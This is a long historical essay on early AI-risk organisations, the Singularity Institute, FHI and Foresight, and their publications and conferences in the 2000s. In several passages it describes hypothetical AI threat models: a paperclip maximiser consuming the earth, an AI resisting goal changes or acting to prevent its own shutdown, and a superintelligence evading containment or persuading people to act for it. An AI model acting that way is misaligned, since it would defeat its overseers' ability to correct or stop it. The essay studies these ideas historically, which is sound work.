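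The main objection is that humanity may not want anything good. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the kinder 20%. Christian Rovner, whom the institute had appointed volunteer coordinator in 2002, said this made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that a bill of rights written into the AI would put the programmers in charge of everyone else, and that if he listed ten rights he "would get at least three Wrong".

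CEV also faces practical objections. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that the plan would be enormously difficult to implement and that human values may not converge. Burden and colleagues ask how much agreement would count as coherence, and regard CEV more as a design philosophy than a blueprint. Yudkowsky declared his CEV essay obsolete within two days of writing it. He had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant one, and he left the confusion in the published text with a note about it.

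The essay also comes close to saying that the institute was alone. Yudkowsky writes that "only the Singularity Institute has even tried" to make sure humanity doesn't spend eternity regretting the choices of an AI's programmers. He had not seen another proposal for AI morality that asked what would happen if its author was wrong. The claim covers only one problem within AI safety and comes from someone with an obvious interest in making it, but it dates from before FHI existed. He also writes that only "a handful of AI projects" might stumble into building something dangerous, and that to his knowledge no more than one of them had the necessary moral caution.

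He still didn't want the institute's supporters to spend their time on the subject. Anyone who wanted to speculate on the SL4 mailing list about what CEV would produce had to donate $10 to the institute for 48 hours of argument, or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the Singularity.

### The 2008 chapter

By the second half of the decade, Yudkowsky was also writing for readers who had no plans to build an AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) presents the danger of AI to people who study other kinds of catastrophe. The chapter came out in 2008 in a book Bostrom co-edited. It mostly explains why intelligent people misjudge the problem, and it contains no design for a Friendly AI.

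Yudkowsky begins by arguing that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He says AI researchers got a bad reputation for promising too much and failing because they believed they knew more than they did. Making a star out of hydrogen is hard too, he points out, but astronomers aren't known for promising to make stars and failing. He thinks the same overconfidence affects predictions about how an advanced AI would behave.

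People usually predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are built in much the same way. An AI could be unlike any human mind, so asking what we would do in its position tells us little. Yudkowsky rejects the assumptions that AI will rebel, as in films, and that great intelligence brings kindness with it. An AI indifferent to people may still destroy them to use their atoms for something else. He mocks arguments that infer motive from ability with the example that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them the size of cities.

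He then distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a philosophical failure, the designers build what they intended, but it turns out to be a bad thing to build. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't do what they intended. He illustrates technical failure with a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but failed in the Army's own tests. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky admits in a note that the story may be apocryphal, but the kind of error it describes is real, and with a superintelligence there might be no chance to test again after a failure.

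The chapter's argument about speed uses an analogy with the first nuclear reactor. Whether a chain reaction grows depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the process dies out after a total of about 1,700 improvements (1 divided by 0.0006). If each leads to 1.0006, it can keep growing without limit. Because the two numbers differ by only about 0.12 percent, an AI project might look slow for years and then speed up suddenly, with little warning in its earlier progress.

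The analogy shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that one is likely. Nobody had measured the corresponding number for an AI, and it might not stay constant, because improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Yudkowsky concludes only that, since we can't rule out a jump, work on safety has to begin before AI looks dangerous.

Unlike *Creating Friendly AI*, which addressed people who might build an AI, the chapter gives everyone else reasons to worry about one. It is the clearest sign in the institute's published work that warning people had become a task in its own right.

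### The case against calling it dedicated

Some of the institute's work in these years seemed to have little to do with safety. In July 2001, a month after *Creating Friendly AI*, it began developing a programming language called Flare under Dmitriy Myshkin. According to Timelines Wiki, Flare was meant to help create a superhuman AI. The institute canceled it in 2003, and staff later told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky had decided this was "the wrong problem to be solving". Flare is good evidence that the institute was still trying to build AI in 2001 and 2002. Its cancellation fits MIRI's date for the change of direction fairly well.

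The writing on rationality took up far more time. From 2006 to April 2009, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on how to think clearly, and in 2009 he started LessWrong. In early 2011 he was turning the essays into two books, and the institute's president, Michael Vassar, was planning an expert panel to make sense of research on subjects such as diet and nutrition. In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox, a supporter who had followed the institute since 2005, writes that since 2008 much of its energy had gone into rationality. He calls this "a distraction" as a strategy for saving humanity from AI.

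One reply to Fox's post explains that Yudkowsky built a community around good thinking because the institute hadn't found enough people who could think sensibly about the future by writing about technology. The institute returned to AI once it had an audience that could follow the argument. Fox had already granted that the tactic brought in committed researchers, and he conceded in the discussion that it had done so "much better" than he had assumed.

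In April 2003, more than three years before the essays began, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed bright programmers and that he planned a book on rationality to attract them. This makes the recruitment argument more credible than one made only after the fact, when an organization can defend almost any activity as recruitment. Many of the institute's later visiting fellows first heard of it through LessWrong. But the argument doesn't cover a panel on nutrition, which the staff described to Karnofsky as work on problems "beyond AI".

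Ten years after it was founded to build an AI, the institute was mostly thinking, writing and recruiting. According to Karnofsky's notes, it spent about $500,000 a year and had four full-time employees, along with several researchers and fellows who received room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month. The staff said they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, which might one day cost several million dollars a year. They listed decision theory and "friendliness theory" among their main activities, and said a central question was how to build something that can keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal.

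Its dealings with Ben Goertzel are harder to explain. Goertzel, an AI researcher, had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in years. The institute made him its director of research in September 2007. In July 2008 it helped him and his company, Novamente, start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Google's Summer of Code program paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer. OpenCog remained central to Goertzel's work at the institute until 2010.

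The institute's defenders can argue that safe AGI still has to be AGI, and that a research director who builds real systems will learn things a theorist won't. This old argument for building AI while studying its dangers would have been enough in 2001. It is less convincing for 2008, because an open-source project gives its results to everybody, including people with no interest in safety. By 2011 the institute's own staff were making this point. When Karnofsky suggested that they prove their ability with patents or commercial products, they answered that releasing knowledge useful for building AGI could "work directly against our mission".

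If they were right about that, supporting OpenCog was a mistake by the institute's own standards. The support came in the same year as Yudkowsky's chapter on the dangers of AI. It was a large exception for such a small organization, but OpenCog was one project among several, and the institute's stated purpose, its main publications and most of its recruiting were directed at making advanced AI safe. It seems fair to call the institute a dedicated AI risk organization from about 2003, and to add that for two or three of those years it was also helping to build the kind of AI it was worried about.

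## How much of the Future of Humanity Institute's work was about AI

FHI is the strongest evidence against the claim that the Singularity Institute was alone. It had paid researchers, an affiliation with a famous university and a director who had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s. But its program was very broad, and AI may have been only a small part of it.

Sandberg, who worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed, describes the role of AI differently in two chapters of his history of the institute. In the chapter on its research, he writes that AI "has been a major focus since the earliest days". In the chapter on its development, he writes that around 2010 existential risk from AI "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research", although it was among the risks that most concerned FHI's members. Both statements can be true if people at FHI talked about AI a lot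 but published little on it.

### Bostrom's papers before FHI

Bostrom was interested in AI several years before he founded his institute. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?", written in 1997 and published in 1998, he estimated that computers would have enough power for human-level AI some time between 2004 and 2024. This kind of forecast starts with a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. The forecaster then works out when hardware, which had been improving at a fairly steady rate, will reach that level.

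That range allows for a very large disagreement about the brain's computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, then 20 years is ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 would disagree about the date by only 20 years. Sandberg also points out that better algorithms could make the hardware estimate irrelevant. The paper is a forecast and is not by itself evidence of concern about safety. But Bostrom was still adding postscripts to it in 2008, so he had not dropped the subject when he became a director.

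By 2001 Bostrom was working on "Existential Risks", which treated machine intelligence as a possible obstacle to a transhuman future, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Bostrom was a committed transhumanist, and he worried about such technologies partly because he hoped for so much from them.

A 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", explains why somebody with those hopes should put safety ahead of speed. It reasons from utilitarianism, the moral view that we should produce as much total well-being as possible. A future civilization could use the enormous resources in space to support happy lives. Each year of delay in reaching them would lose some of that well-being, but extinction would lose all of it. If a civilization could flourish for a billion years, arriving 1,000 years late would take away one millionth of that time, while an extra 1 percent chance of extinction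 would take away ten million years on average. A utilitarian should therefore accept a very long delay in exchange for a small gain in safety. If MIRI's dates are right, the Singularity Institute was moving away from its own emphasis on speed at about the same time.

Bostrom's most famous argument about AI also dates from 2003, when he published "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". If people gave a powerful AI the job of increasing a paperclip factory's output, and it was able to improve itself, it would, because a more capable AI can make more paperclips. Its goal would have no upper limit, so it would keep looking for metal, energy and space. In the passage that Ough quotes, it ends by converting "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Humanity wouldn't survive, even though the AI hadn't malfunctioned and had nothing against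 people.

The Singularity Institute's 2001 story about green cars shows why an AI might resist a change to its goal. The paperclip story also shows that a goal nobody would think dangerous can be disastrous if the AI is powerful enough. An AI that intelligent would probably realize that its owners never wanted this, but that knowledge would make no difference if its goal was to make paperclips rather than to do what its owners want.

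A more serious objection came from inside FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, the Foresight Institute co-founder who had moved to Oxford in 2011, argued that people seldom need an AI that acts as an agent with goals. He argued that a collection of AI services could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence, and he thought companies were more likely to build those. If he is right, we could avoid making the kind of AI that the paperclip argument describes, though someone might still make it.

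The Future of Humanity Institute's website lists papers that predate the institute, including two more by Bostrom on AI from 2003. One is a reply to his critics in the journal *Futures*, so he came to FHI with a public position on AI that other academics had already criticized.

### Human enhancement came first

In 2005 the new Future of Humanity Institute announced that it would study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". Its first list of research programs began with global catastrophic risks and the question of which threats were the biggest. Outsiders could see that AI was included. The journal Collapse, in its introduction to an interview with Bostrom, mentioned "the emergence of nonhuman intelligences" among the existential risks that FHI wanted to address.

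FHI had no program devoted to AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom named three "work streams" at FHI's welcome event: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying big questions. AI would have come under global catastrophic risks, where nuclear war and asteroids also got attention.

At first, FHI gave the most attention to human enhancement. Its first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of improving human abilities. FHI and a neighboring Oxford group, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, handled the part on cognitive enhancement, such as using drugs or devices that might improve memory or concentration. Sandberg built the project's website and helped organize its workshops in May 2006 and March 2007.

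In a 2006 paper that had nothing to do with AI, for example, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for people who think it would be bad to make humans more intelligent. These people should consider whether it would be good to make humans *less* intelligent. If they reject that too, they need to explain why the present level is best. Otherwise, they may simply prefer whatever already exists.

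The subject FHI wrote about most may not have been the one its researchers cared about most. Sandberg recalls that they tried to produce the "deliverables" their grant required while protecting some time for the questions that really interested them. They also felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize as academic work. Enhancement was a respectable topic in applied ethics, whereas most mainstream thinkers then did not expect AI to progress very fast.

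No one seems to have been hired to work on AI in FHI's early years, which is stronger evidence of its focus than the topics its researchers chose. According to Timelines Wiki, the research fellows who arrived in 2006 included Rebecca Roache, who worked on the ethics of enhancement and new technology, Rafaela Hillerbrand, who worked on decisions under risk and uncertainty, and Nicholas Shackel, who worked on theoretical ethics. Sandberg's doctorate was in computational neuroscience. He and Bostrom were interested in AI, but also in many other subjects.

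FHI's official research areas had changed little by September 2009, when it advertised a two-year research fellowship. The advertisement, in Moral Machines' *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009), lists them as global catastrophic risks, methodology and rationality, the impacts of future technologies, and the ethics of human enhancement. AI research could have fit under catastrophic risks or future technologies, but nothing in the advertisement suggested that FHI was looking for someone to do it.

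FHI's mission statements are less useful as evidence. Sandberg collected the versions that appeared on its website between 2005 and 2020, and none of them mentions AI, even though FHI started an AI governance team during that period that grew into its largest group. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what people at FHI were doing in 2007 from the absence of AI in a mission statement that year.

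### Whole brain emulation

FHI's project on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into a computer, could count as early work on AI. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its structure, convert the scan into a software model of how the parts work together, and run the model. If the copy were good enough, it should think as the original did. IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008) defines emulation as "one-to-one modelling of the function of the human brain". It describes the engineering problem as formidable but with a clear goal, which might be reached by extending existing technology.

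FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, inviting specialists in fields such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom then wrote *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a technical report of about 130 pages on the science and technology that an emulation would require. Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, quoted the report's reasons for the project on the blog Overcoming Bias: brains that could be copied like software might have immense economic effects, and "even low probability events of such magnitude merit investigation".

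People could disagree about whether this was AI risk work. An emulation would be a machine with human-level intelligence that its owner could copy or run on faster hardware, so emulation is one possible route to superintelligence. Studying how much computing power an emulation needs may also help people forecast other kinds of AI.

However, the roadmap is mainly about how people could build an emulation, not about how one might cause a catastrophe. The usual worry about AI is that its goals could be quite unlike ours, while an emulation would begin with the goals of the person whose brain was scanned, though those could also be bad, depending on the person. Many transhumanists also had a personal reason to be interested in emulation, since, as Ough notes, it might one day be a solution to biological death. Sandberg did later write about its risks with Peter Eckersley in "Is Brain Emulation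 Dangerous?", but not until 2013.

The roadmap seems better classified as research on a technology related to AI than as research on AI risk. Sandberg's final report also lists brain emulation under its own heading, separate from "AI Risk and Alignment". Counting the roadmap as AI risk research would make little difference to the totals.

### Counting the publications

FHI published a lot for its size. Between November 2005 and July 2007, Sandberg reports, it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations. These totals do not show what the publications were about, but the list on the Future of Humanity Institute's website gives the titles. Sorting the entries dated 2005 to 2010 by title produces these figures:

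| Year | Entries | AI | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| 2006 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| 2007 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| 2008 | 28 | 0 | 2 |
| 2009 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 119 | 5 | 2 |

About 4 percent of the entries are about AI, or 6 percent if brain emulation is included. More than 20 entries have enhancement or posthumans in their titles.

Of the five entries on AI, only *Utility Indifference* is new work on its dangers. It is a 2010 technical report by the mathematician Stuart Armstrong about making an AI indifferent to certain facts about the world. Three of the other entries are versions of the same short piece by Bostrom on the ethical principles for creating artificial minds, which is a different question from whether those minds would be dangerous. The remaining entry is a reprint of his 2003 paper.

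Indifference could be useful if people need to switch an AI off. Suppose an AI expects to score 10 points if it keeps running and 2 if somebody shuts it down, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. If its designers add 8 points to its score whenever a shutdown happens, it expects 10 points either way and gains nothing by interfering. One difficulty with the idea is that the AI also has no reason to protect the off switch. But indifference was an attempt to solve a technical problem in AI safety, of the kind people usually associate with the Singularity Institute.

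The website list contains duplicates and includes research that people did outside FHI, such as a paper by Armstrong on geometry and several by Hanson on prediction markets. Keeping only the entries that name Bostrom or Sandberg as an author or editor removes most of the outside work and leaves about 80 entries. Four of those concern AI, so the share is still only about 5 percent.

Counting by title can also miss relevant work. The 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* includes Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, but its title puts it in another category. "What Is a Singleton?" (2006) discusses a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which is one possible result of building a superintelligence. Reading every paper would probably turn up more passages like these. But even if the true number of publications on AI were twice the count, it would be less than a tenth of the total.

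The count may also be a poor measure of interest because work on the subjects closest to AI was appearing in technical reports, where academic respectability mattered least. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*, FHI used these reports for work that was too brief, too technical or "far from the mainstream interest" for a journal. It issued only four before 2011, and two were *Utility Indifference* and the brain emulation roadmap. This fits Sandberg's description of a group that was more interested in AI than it could easily show in journals.

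FHI was therefore not a dedicated AI risk organization in the 2000s, and it never presented itself as one. It does meet the weaker standard of employing people who research AI risk among other subjects, because Bostrom had published on the dangers and continued to think about them. But this research probably amounted to less than one person's full-time work until Bostrom began a new book in 2009.

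### The chapter that became *Superintelligence*

The new book was supposed to cover existential risk in general, with one chapter on AI. Sandberg writes that this chapter got "out of hand" because the problem of superintelligent machines, especially ones that improve themselves, turned out to be much deeper than Bostrom had expected. The chapter became a long research project and then a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. An FHI study group on AGI discussed the drafts, and some of the discussions led to papers.

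Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) developed two claims that Sandberg lists among FHI's main contributions. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a highly intelligent machine need not have good aims. The second, instrumental convergence, extended Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources. Sandberg describes this work as formalizing discussions already under way among people concerned with AI safety.

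FHI's work on enhancement was ending at the same time. By 2010, its researchers thought that enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophic risks. The academic debate had also settled into fairly fixed positions, so another paper was unlikely to change many minds. Sandberg describes this as FHI's normal practice of taking up a neglected subject, showing that progress was possible, and leaving it to others once it was established.

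Ough gives more weight to events outside Oxford. He connects FHI's growing attention to AI with the early 2010s, when the field was recovering from an "AI winter", a period of low funding and slow progress. The recovery may have encouraged FHI to continue, but it probably did not start the change, because Bostrom began the book in 2009 and a manuscript on superintelligence was ready to show others by January 2011, before most of that decade's advances in machine learning.

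### The 2011 conference and the first safety researchers

FHI circulated that early manuscript at its Winter Intelligence Conference on 14 to 17 January 2011. This was the first FHI conference explicitly about AI, which had been one topic among several at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The 2011 meeting brought together philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, and Sandberg treats it as the beginning of FHI's move toward AI as a primary subject.

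Some of the speakers were building AI. Demis Hassabis spoke months after co-founding DeepMind. Another speaker was Moshe Looks, whom Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited transcript of a phone call that May, describes as Google's lead developer of AGI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, quoted Looks while explaining that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". If Tallinn was right, bringing such people together with Bostrom was useful for safety, regardless of what anyone later published.

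In the same year, Sandberg and Bostrom published their *Machine Intelligence Survey* as an FHI technical report. In their previous survey, in 2008, they had asked people at the catastrophic risks conference to guess the chances of various kinds of disaster before 2100. The new survey was entirely about machine intelligence. Sandberg credits FHI with pioneering systematic surveys of what experts expect from AI, a method that became common. He says the main lesson from such surveys is how little the experts agree, and that there are good reasons to doubt their forecasts, individually or combined. Surveys like these are better evidence of what people in the field believed than of when advanced AI would arrive.

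FHI also began to hire people specifically for AI safety. According to Timelines Wiki, Armstrong became a research fellow in September 2011, the year after FHI published his report on indifference. Daniel Dewey followed in 2012. Sandberg calls both "technical AI safety researchers", a description that fits none of the earlier fellows.

The publications changed quickly after that. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on "oracle" AI, a system that its owners keep isolated and use only to answer questions. Nine of the dozen or so entries for that year on the Future of Humanity Institute's list concern AI. Four of the nine are by Vincent Müller, a philosopher who did not become a research fellow until 2013, but more than half of the remaining entries still concern AI. In December 2012 FHI held another conference, this time on the impacts and risks of AGI.

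If "the 2000s" ended in December 2009, nearly all of this happened too late to count. Bostrom had started his book by then, but FHI had not yet held a conference on AI or hired its first AI safety researcher. If the period runs until the Singularity Institute changed its name in January 2013, it includes both conferences, the survey and both appointments, and FHI looks like a much stronger counterexample.

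## AI at the Foresight Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation

The Foresight Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation both named AI among the technologies that might do great harm, but that doesn't mean they worked on the problem. Foresight had more of a record on the subject than Lifeboat. Its position was somewhat like that of FHI, which published very little on AI risk for most of the decade but had a director who was thinking about it. One of Foresight's founders had written about dangerous AI in the 1980s, and the man who became its president in 2009 had written a book on machine ethics.

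### Safety rules for nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made molecular manufacturing widely known, Eric Drexler devoted a chapter to thinking machines. He was mainly interested in AI that could do engineering. An automated engineer running on hardware much faster than the brain could do years of design work in a short time, including designing better molecular machines. Those machines could build better computers to run the automated engineer even faster. This process is much like Good's intelligence explosion, but it includes manufacturing as well as design.

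Drexler also thought the combination was dangerous. He argued, for example, that governments have always needed people to do the work. A state with advanced AI and assemblers, which are machines that build things molecule by molecule, would no longer need its people and could get rid of them. The AI in this argument does what its owners want, whereas the Singularity Institute worried more about an AI that would destroy humanity without anybody wanting it to. But Drexler was still describing a catastrophe that AI would help cause, and he published the argument 14 years before the Singularity Institute opened.

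The safety rules Foresight wrote were for nanotechnology. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, with a sister organization, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The first public version of the resulting guidelines came out on 14 June 2000, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Much of the worry was that a molecular machine could copy itself, escape and evolve.

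The Foresight Institute recommended several ways to prevent this. Designers could make the machine depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, so that it would stop working outside the laboratory. They could broadcast the instructions it needed to copy itself. If the machine carried its own blueprint, they should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would turn all of it into nonsense. A mutant could then never build a working copy of itself, so the machines could not evolve.

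The guidelines don't cover AI. Neil Jacobstein, who led the work on them, was still revising them six years later. By 2004 he had recast them as scorecards for self-assessment, and the sixth draft, his *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), kept that form, with scores from 0 to 5. That draft still covered only nanotechnology, even though Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy had commented on the previous one. Joy, a computer scientist, had warned in *Wired* magazine in 2000 about robots as well as nanotechnology.

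Some of Foresight's reasoning would also apply to AI. It argued that even a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it, and the Singularity Institute later said something similar about a treaty on AI. The safeguards would be less useful for AI, because they depend on the machine being unable to think of a way around them. A superintelligent machine might work out how to make the vitamin it depended on, or persuade somebody to supply it. The Singularity Institute published its guidelines on Friendly AI exactly a year after Foresight's, perhaps by coincidence.

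### The two gatherings of 2000

Foresight's supporters discussed the danger of AI, and they planned to do so before the Singularity Institute existed. From 19 to 21 May 2000, two months before the institute opened, Foresight held a weekend meeting in Palo Alto called "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity". Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000) describes a meeting for 200 people, who would choose among workshops of 10, 25 or 80 participants. The topics list, Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), has about 65 entries, from wearable computers to private currencies, and two of them are directly about dangerous AI.

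Peter Voss, an AI developer, offered a session called "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". He asked participants to assume that human-level AI was possible and would probably arrive within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident. Such an AI could redesign itself better than people could and reprogram its main goals. Voss found it hard to see how anyone could contain or outsmart it, since it might act directly or persuade people to act for it.

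That left the question of whether people could predict or guide the AI's goals. Voss suggested that they imagine themselves in its place and ask what morality a rational mind would develop. He also suggested considering how the AI's surroundings would affect its view of humans, and whether motives built deeply into it would keep directing its choices. *Creating Friendly AI* took up a very similar problem a year later. Yudkowsky came to distrust imagining oneself in the AI's place, because its mind could be quite unlike a human one.

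J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, offered a session on "Machine Rights". It was mostly about whether people could make machines at least as ethical as themselves. Hall started with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which make the robots in Asimov's fiction protect and obey people. He thought such rules would fail. Corporations hire very clever people to get around the tax laws, and he considered it silly to expect a far more intelligent AI to behave differently. He wanted machines that know right from wrong and *want* to do the right thing. He called the alternative, creating "hyperintelligent superhuman sociopaths", "a blatantly stupid thing to do".

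Three other topics came close to AI risk. Bostrom was listed as a leader of a robotics session, and its notes include the question of whether self-improving AI would run away to superintelligence or slow down with diminishing returns. Another question, from a session on trust, was whether anyone debugging a human-level AI should take the Hippocratic oath. According to the notes for a session on uploading (brain emulation), AI would probably come first, so people needed to discuss how to beat it or whether it would be benign.

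Together, these are five of about 65 topics, or 8 percent, slightly more than AI's share of FHI's publications from 2005 to 2010. The comparison overstates Foresight's work on AI relative to FHI's, because leading a discussion takes much less work than writing a paper.

The organizers also did not mention AI risk in their goals. Their announcement, which Grigg copied to an email list in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute* (2000), lists eight questions whose outcome they wanted to influence, including who gets nanotechnology first, who owns the resources of space, and whether people can prevent nanotech warfare. The question closest to AI is "which entities will have 'human rights'?"

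Brian Atkins, who co-founded the Singularity Institute that July, left the conference disappointed. In *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference* (2000), he wrote that Foresight seemed to be "remaining very focused on nanotech only". Minsky and Kurzweil did not attend. Atkins had some reason to see a gap, since he was about to start his own organization, but the organizers' list of questions supports his impression. He also complained that very few people there wanted to speed up the Singularity, so the gap he had in mind in May 2000 was for an organization that would bring about superintelligence, and only later for one that would make it safe.

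By the next gathering, on 8 to 10 September, the Singularity Institute existed and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. According to the program, Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000), he had "a plan for making it happen sooner", where "it" was machine intelligence. The program more or less described machine intelligence as something he thought "we need right now". This fits the institute's original purpose, and the description of his talk doesn't mention danger.

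The same program lists Peter Thiel, Vernor Vinge and Marvin Minsky, but the only talk that Foresight announced as being about preventing accidents and abuse was Jacobstein's, on nanotechnology. Thiel was to talk about how PayPal, the payments company he had co-founded, might free people's money from government restrictions. Minsky, whose attendance was only "PROBABLE", was to talk about the state of AI and when machine intelligence would arrive. Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularized the idea of the Singularity, was to give his views on it. He may well have raised the danger of AI, since he had warned in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would end the human era.

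Foresight continued to host debate about AI. In spring 2001 its news site carried Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, which invited comments on the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* and proposed discussing it at Foresight's gathering that weekend. Yudkowsky was by then a Senior Associate of Foresight. The site also carried Voss's *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, a response to a paper Hall had put online in 2000. Voss objected that Hall had ruled out a morality based on reason and had never properly defined or defended group success, the goal his theory seemed to assume.

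These were serious arguments about how to make a machine good. The people who made them were Foresight supporters writing on their own behalf, so the work is Foresight's only in the weak sense that Foresight hosted it.

### Hall on machine ethics and the speed of takeoff

Hall pursued the subject further than anyone else who ran Foresight in this period. His *Curriculum Vitae* describes "Ethics for Machines" as "one of the seminal works" of machine ethics, and lists several more papers on the subject. His book *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine* came out in 2007. According to Peter's *Beyond AI* (2007), a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, the first two thirds of the book survey what was known about AI, with guesses about when and how it will take off. The ethics comes near the end, in chapters listed in the contents as "Evolutionary Ethics", "Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics"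 and "The Age of Virtuous Machines".

Hall was optimistic about how moral such machines could be. People are selfish partly because evolution favored ancestors who looked after themselves and their relatives. A machine that people design doesn't have to inherit that selfishness. Hall also thought that humans had become more moral as they understood more, so a machine that began with a conscience might become better than its makers as well as more intelligent.

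The weak point in Hall's argument is the link between intelligence and goodness. Yudkowsky rejected it in his 2008 chapter, and Bostrom later argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Hall could reply that he wanted designers to build in a conscience and did not expect goodness to appear by itself. But he would still need to show that the conscience would last while the machine rewrote itself. *Creating Friendly AI* is mostly about that problem.

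Hall also doubted that one AI would suddenly leave everyone else behind. He argued that an AI as capable as one good researcher would add just one researcher to a field of thousands. It would probably do better to sell its skills and buy improvements from others than to redesign itself alone. On this view, AI would advance along with the rest of the economy, which could still grow extremely fast.

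In *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, a message to Foresight's members apparently from late 2008, Hall argued that AI and nanotechnology had gone wrong in the same way. Both fields had turned to useful products and neglected what he called autogeny, the ability of a system to make or improve itself. A GPS unit would have amazed an AI researcher in the 1960s, but it doesn't help build the next AI device. A machine that can learn new skills, however, might help build its successor.

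Hall expected this loop to close in AI within about a decade, and in nanotechnology in the decade after that. Almost everything would then start changing at "Moore's Law rates", the rate at which computers had been improving. *Foresight 2010*, the Foresight Institute's announcement of its next conference, says that since the Industrial Revolution economies have grown by up to 7 percent a year and computing capability by up to 70 percent. An economy growing at 7 percent doubles in about ten years, while one growing at 70 percent doubles in about 16 months and is roughly 200 times as large after ten years.

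Growth like that would transform the world, but people would have years to notice it and correct mistakes. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor allows for a jump that leaves no time. The disagreement affects what kind of organization people think they need. If an AI might pass beyond human control almost without warning, somebody has to solve the safety problem beforehand, and an institute that does nothing else makes sense. If AI and manufacturing will speed up together over several years, a group that watches all of these technologies seems more reasonable. Hall's message to members has only one sentence about risk: "Let's hope we have enough foresight that the changes will be improvements."

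Hall, who did research on the ethics of superhuman AI, was president of Foresight in 2009 and 2010. For those two years, his leadership brings Foresight close to the second of the three levels, where FHI belongs. But he had done most of that research before he took the job, and he had many other interests. At a conference on global catastrophic risks in November 2008, for example, he spoke about a "weather machine" that would use nanotechnology to control the climate.

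### The January 2010 conference

Foresight's conference in Palo Alto in January 2010 was the clearest result of Hall's presidency. It marked 20 years since the first Foresight conference on nanotechnology, and its subject was the "synergy" of molecular manufacturing and AGI. According to the announcement, the original vision of nanotechnology was both to work with atomic precision and to build systems that can reproduce themselves. Other scientists had taken up the first goal, so Foresight would now concentrate on the second, "from nanofactories to self-improving AIs".

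This was a change from 2000, since AGI now had equal billing with nanotechnology. But the conference was mainly about growth. Foresight Institute (2010) describes the conference's purpose as examining how manufacturing and intellectual work might begin to grow exponentially, and the probable effects. Catastrophe would be one of those effects, but the description doesn't mention it.

Foresight posted 17 videos of the conference. The titles or subjects of eight talks appear on its page, on Hall's curriculum vitae and in an attendee's notes:

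| Talk | Speaker or affiliation | Squarely about AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| "Adaptive and Self-Reflective Systems" | Cornell University | No |
| "Profiles of the Future" | Stanford University | No |
| "Economics of Nanotech and AI" | Santa Clara University | No |
| "Don't Fear the Singularity, but Be Careful: Friendly AI Design" | Singularity Institute | Yes |
| "Uplifting One Billion People in Ten Years" | Reliance GP | No |
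| "A New Direction in AI Research" | Not given | No |
| "Roadmaps to Nanotech and AGI" | J. Storrs Hall | No |
| "Economics of the Singularity" | Robin Hanson | No |

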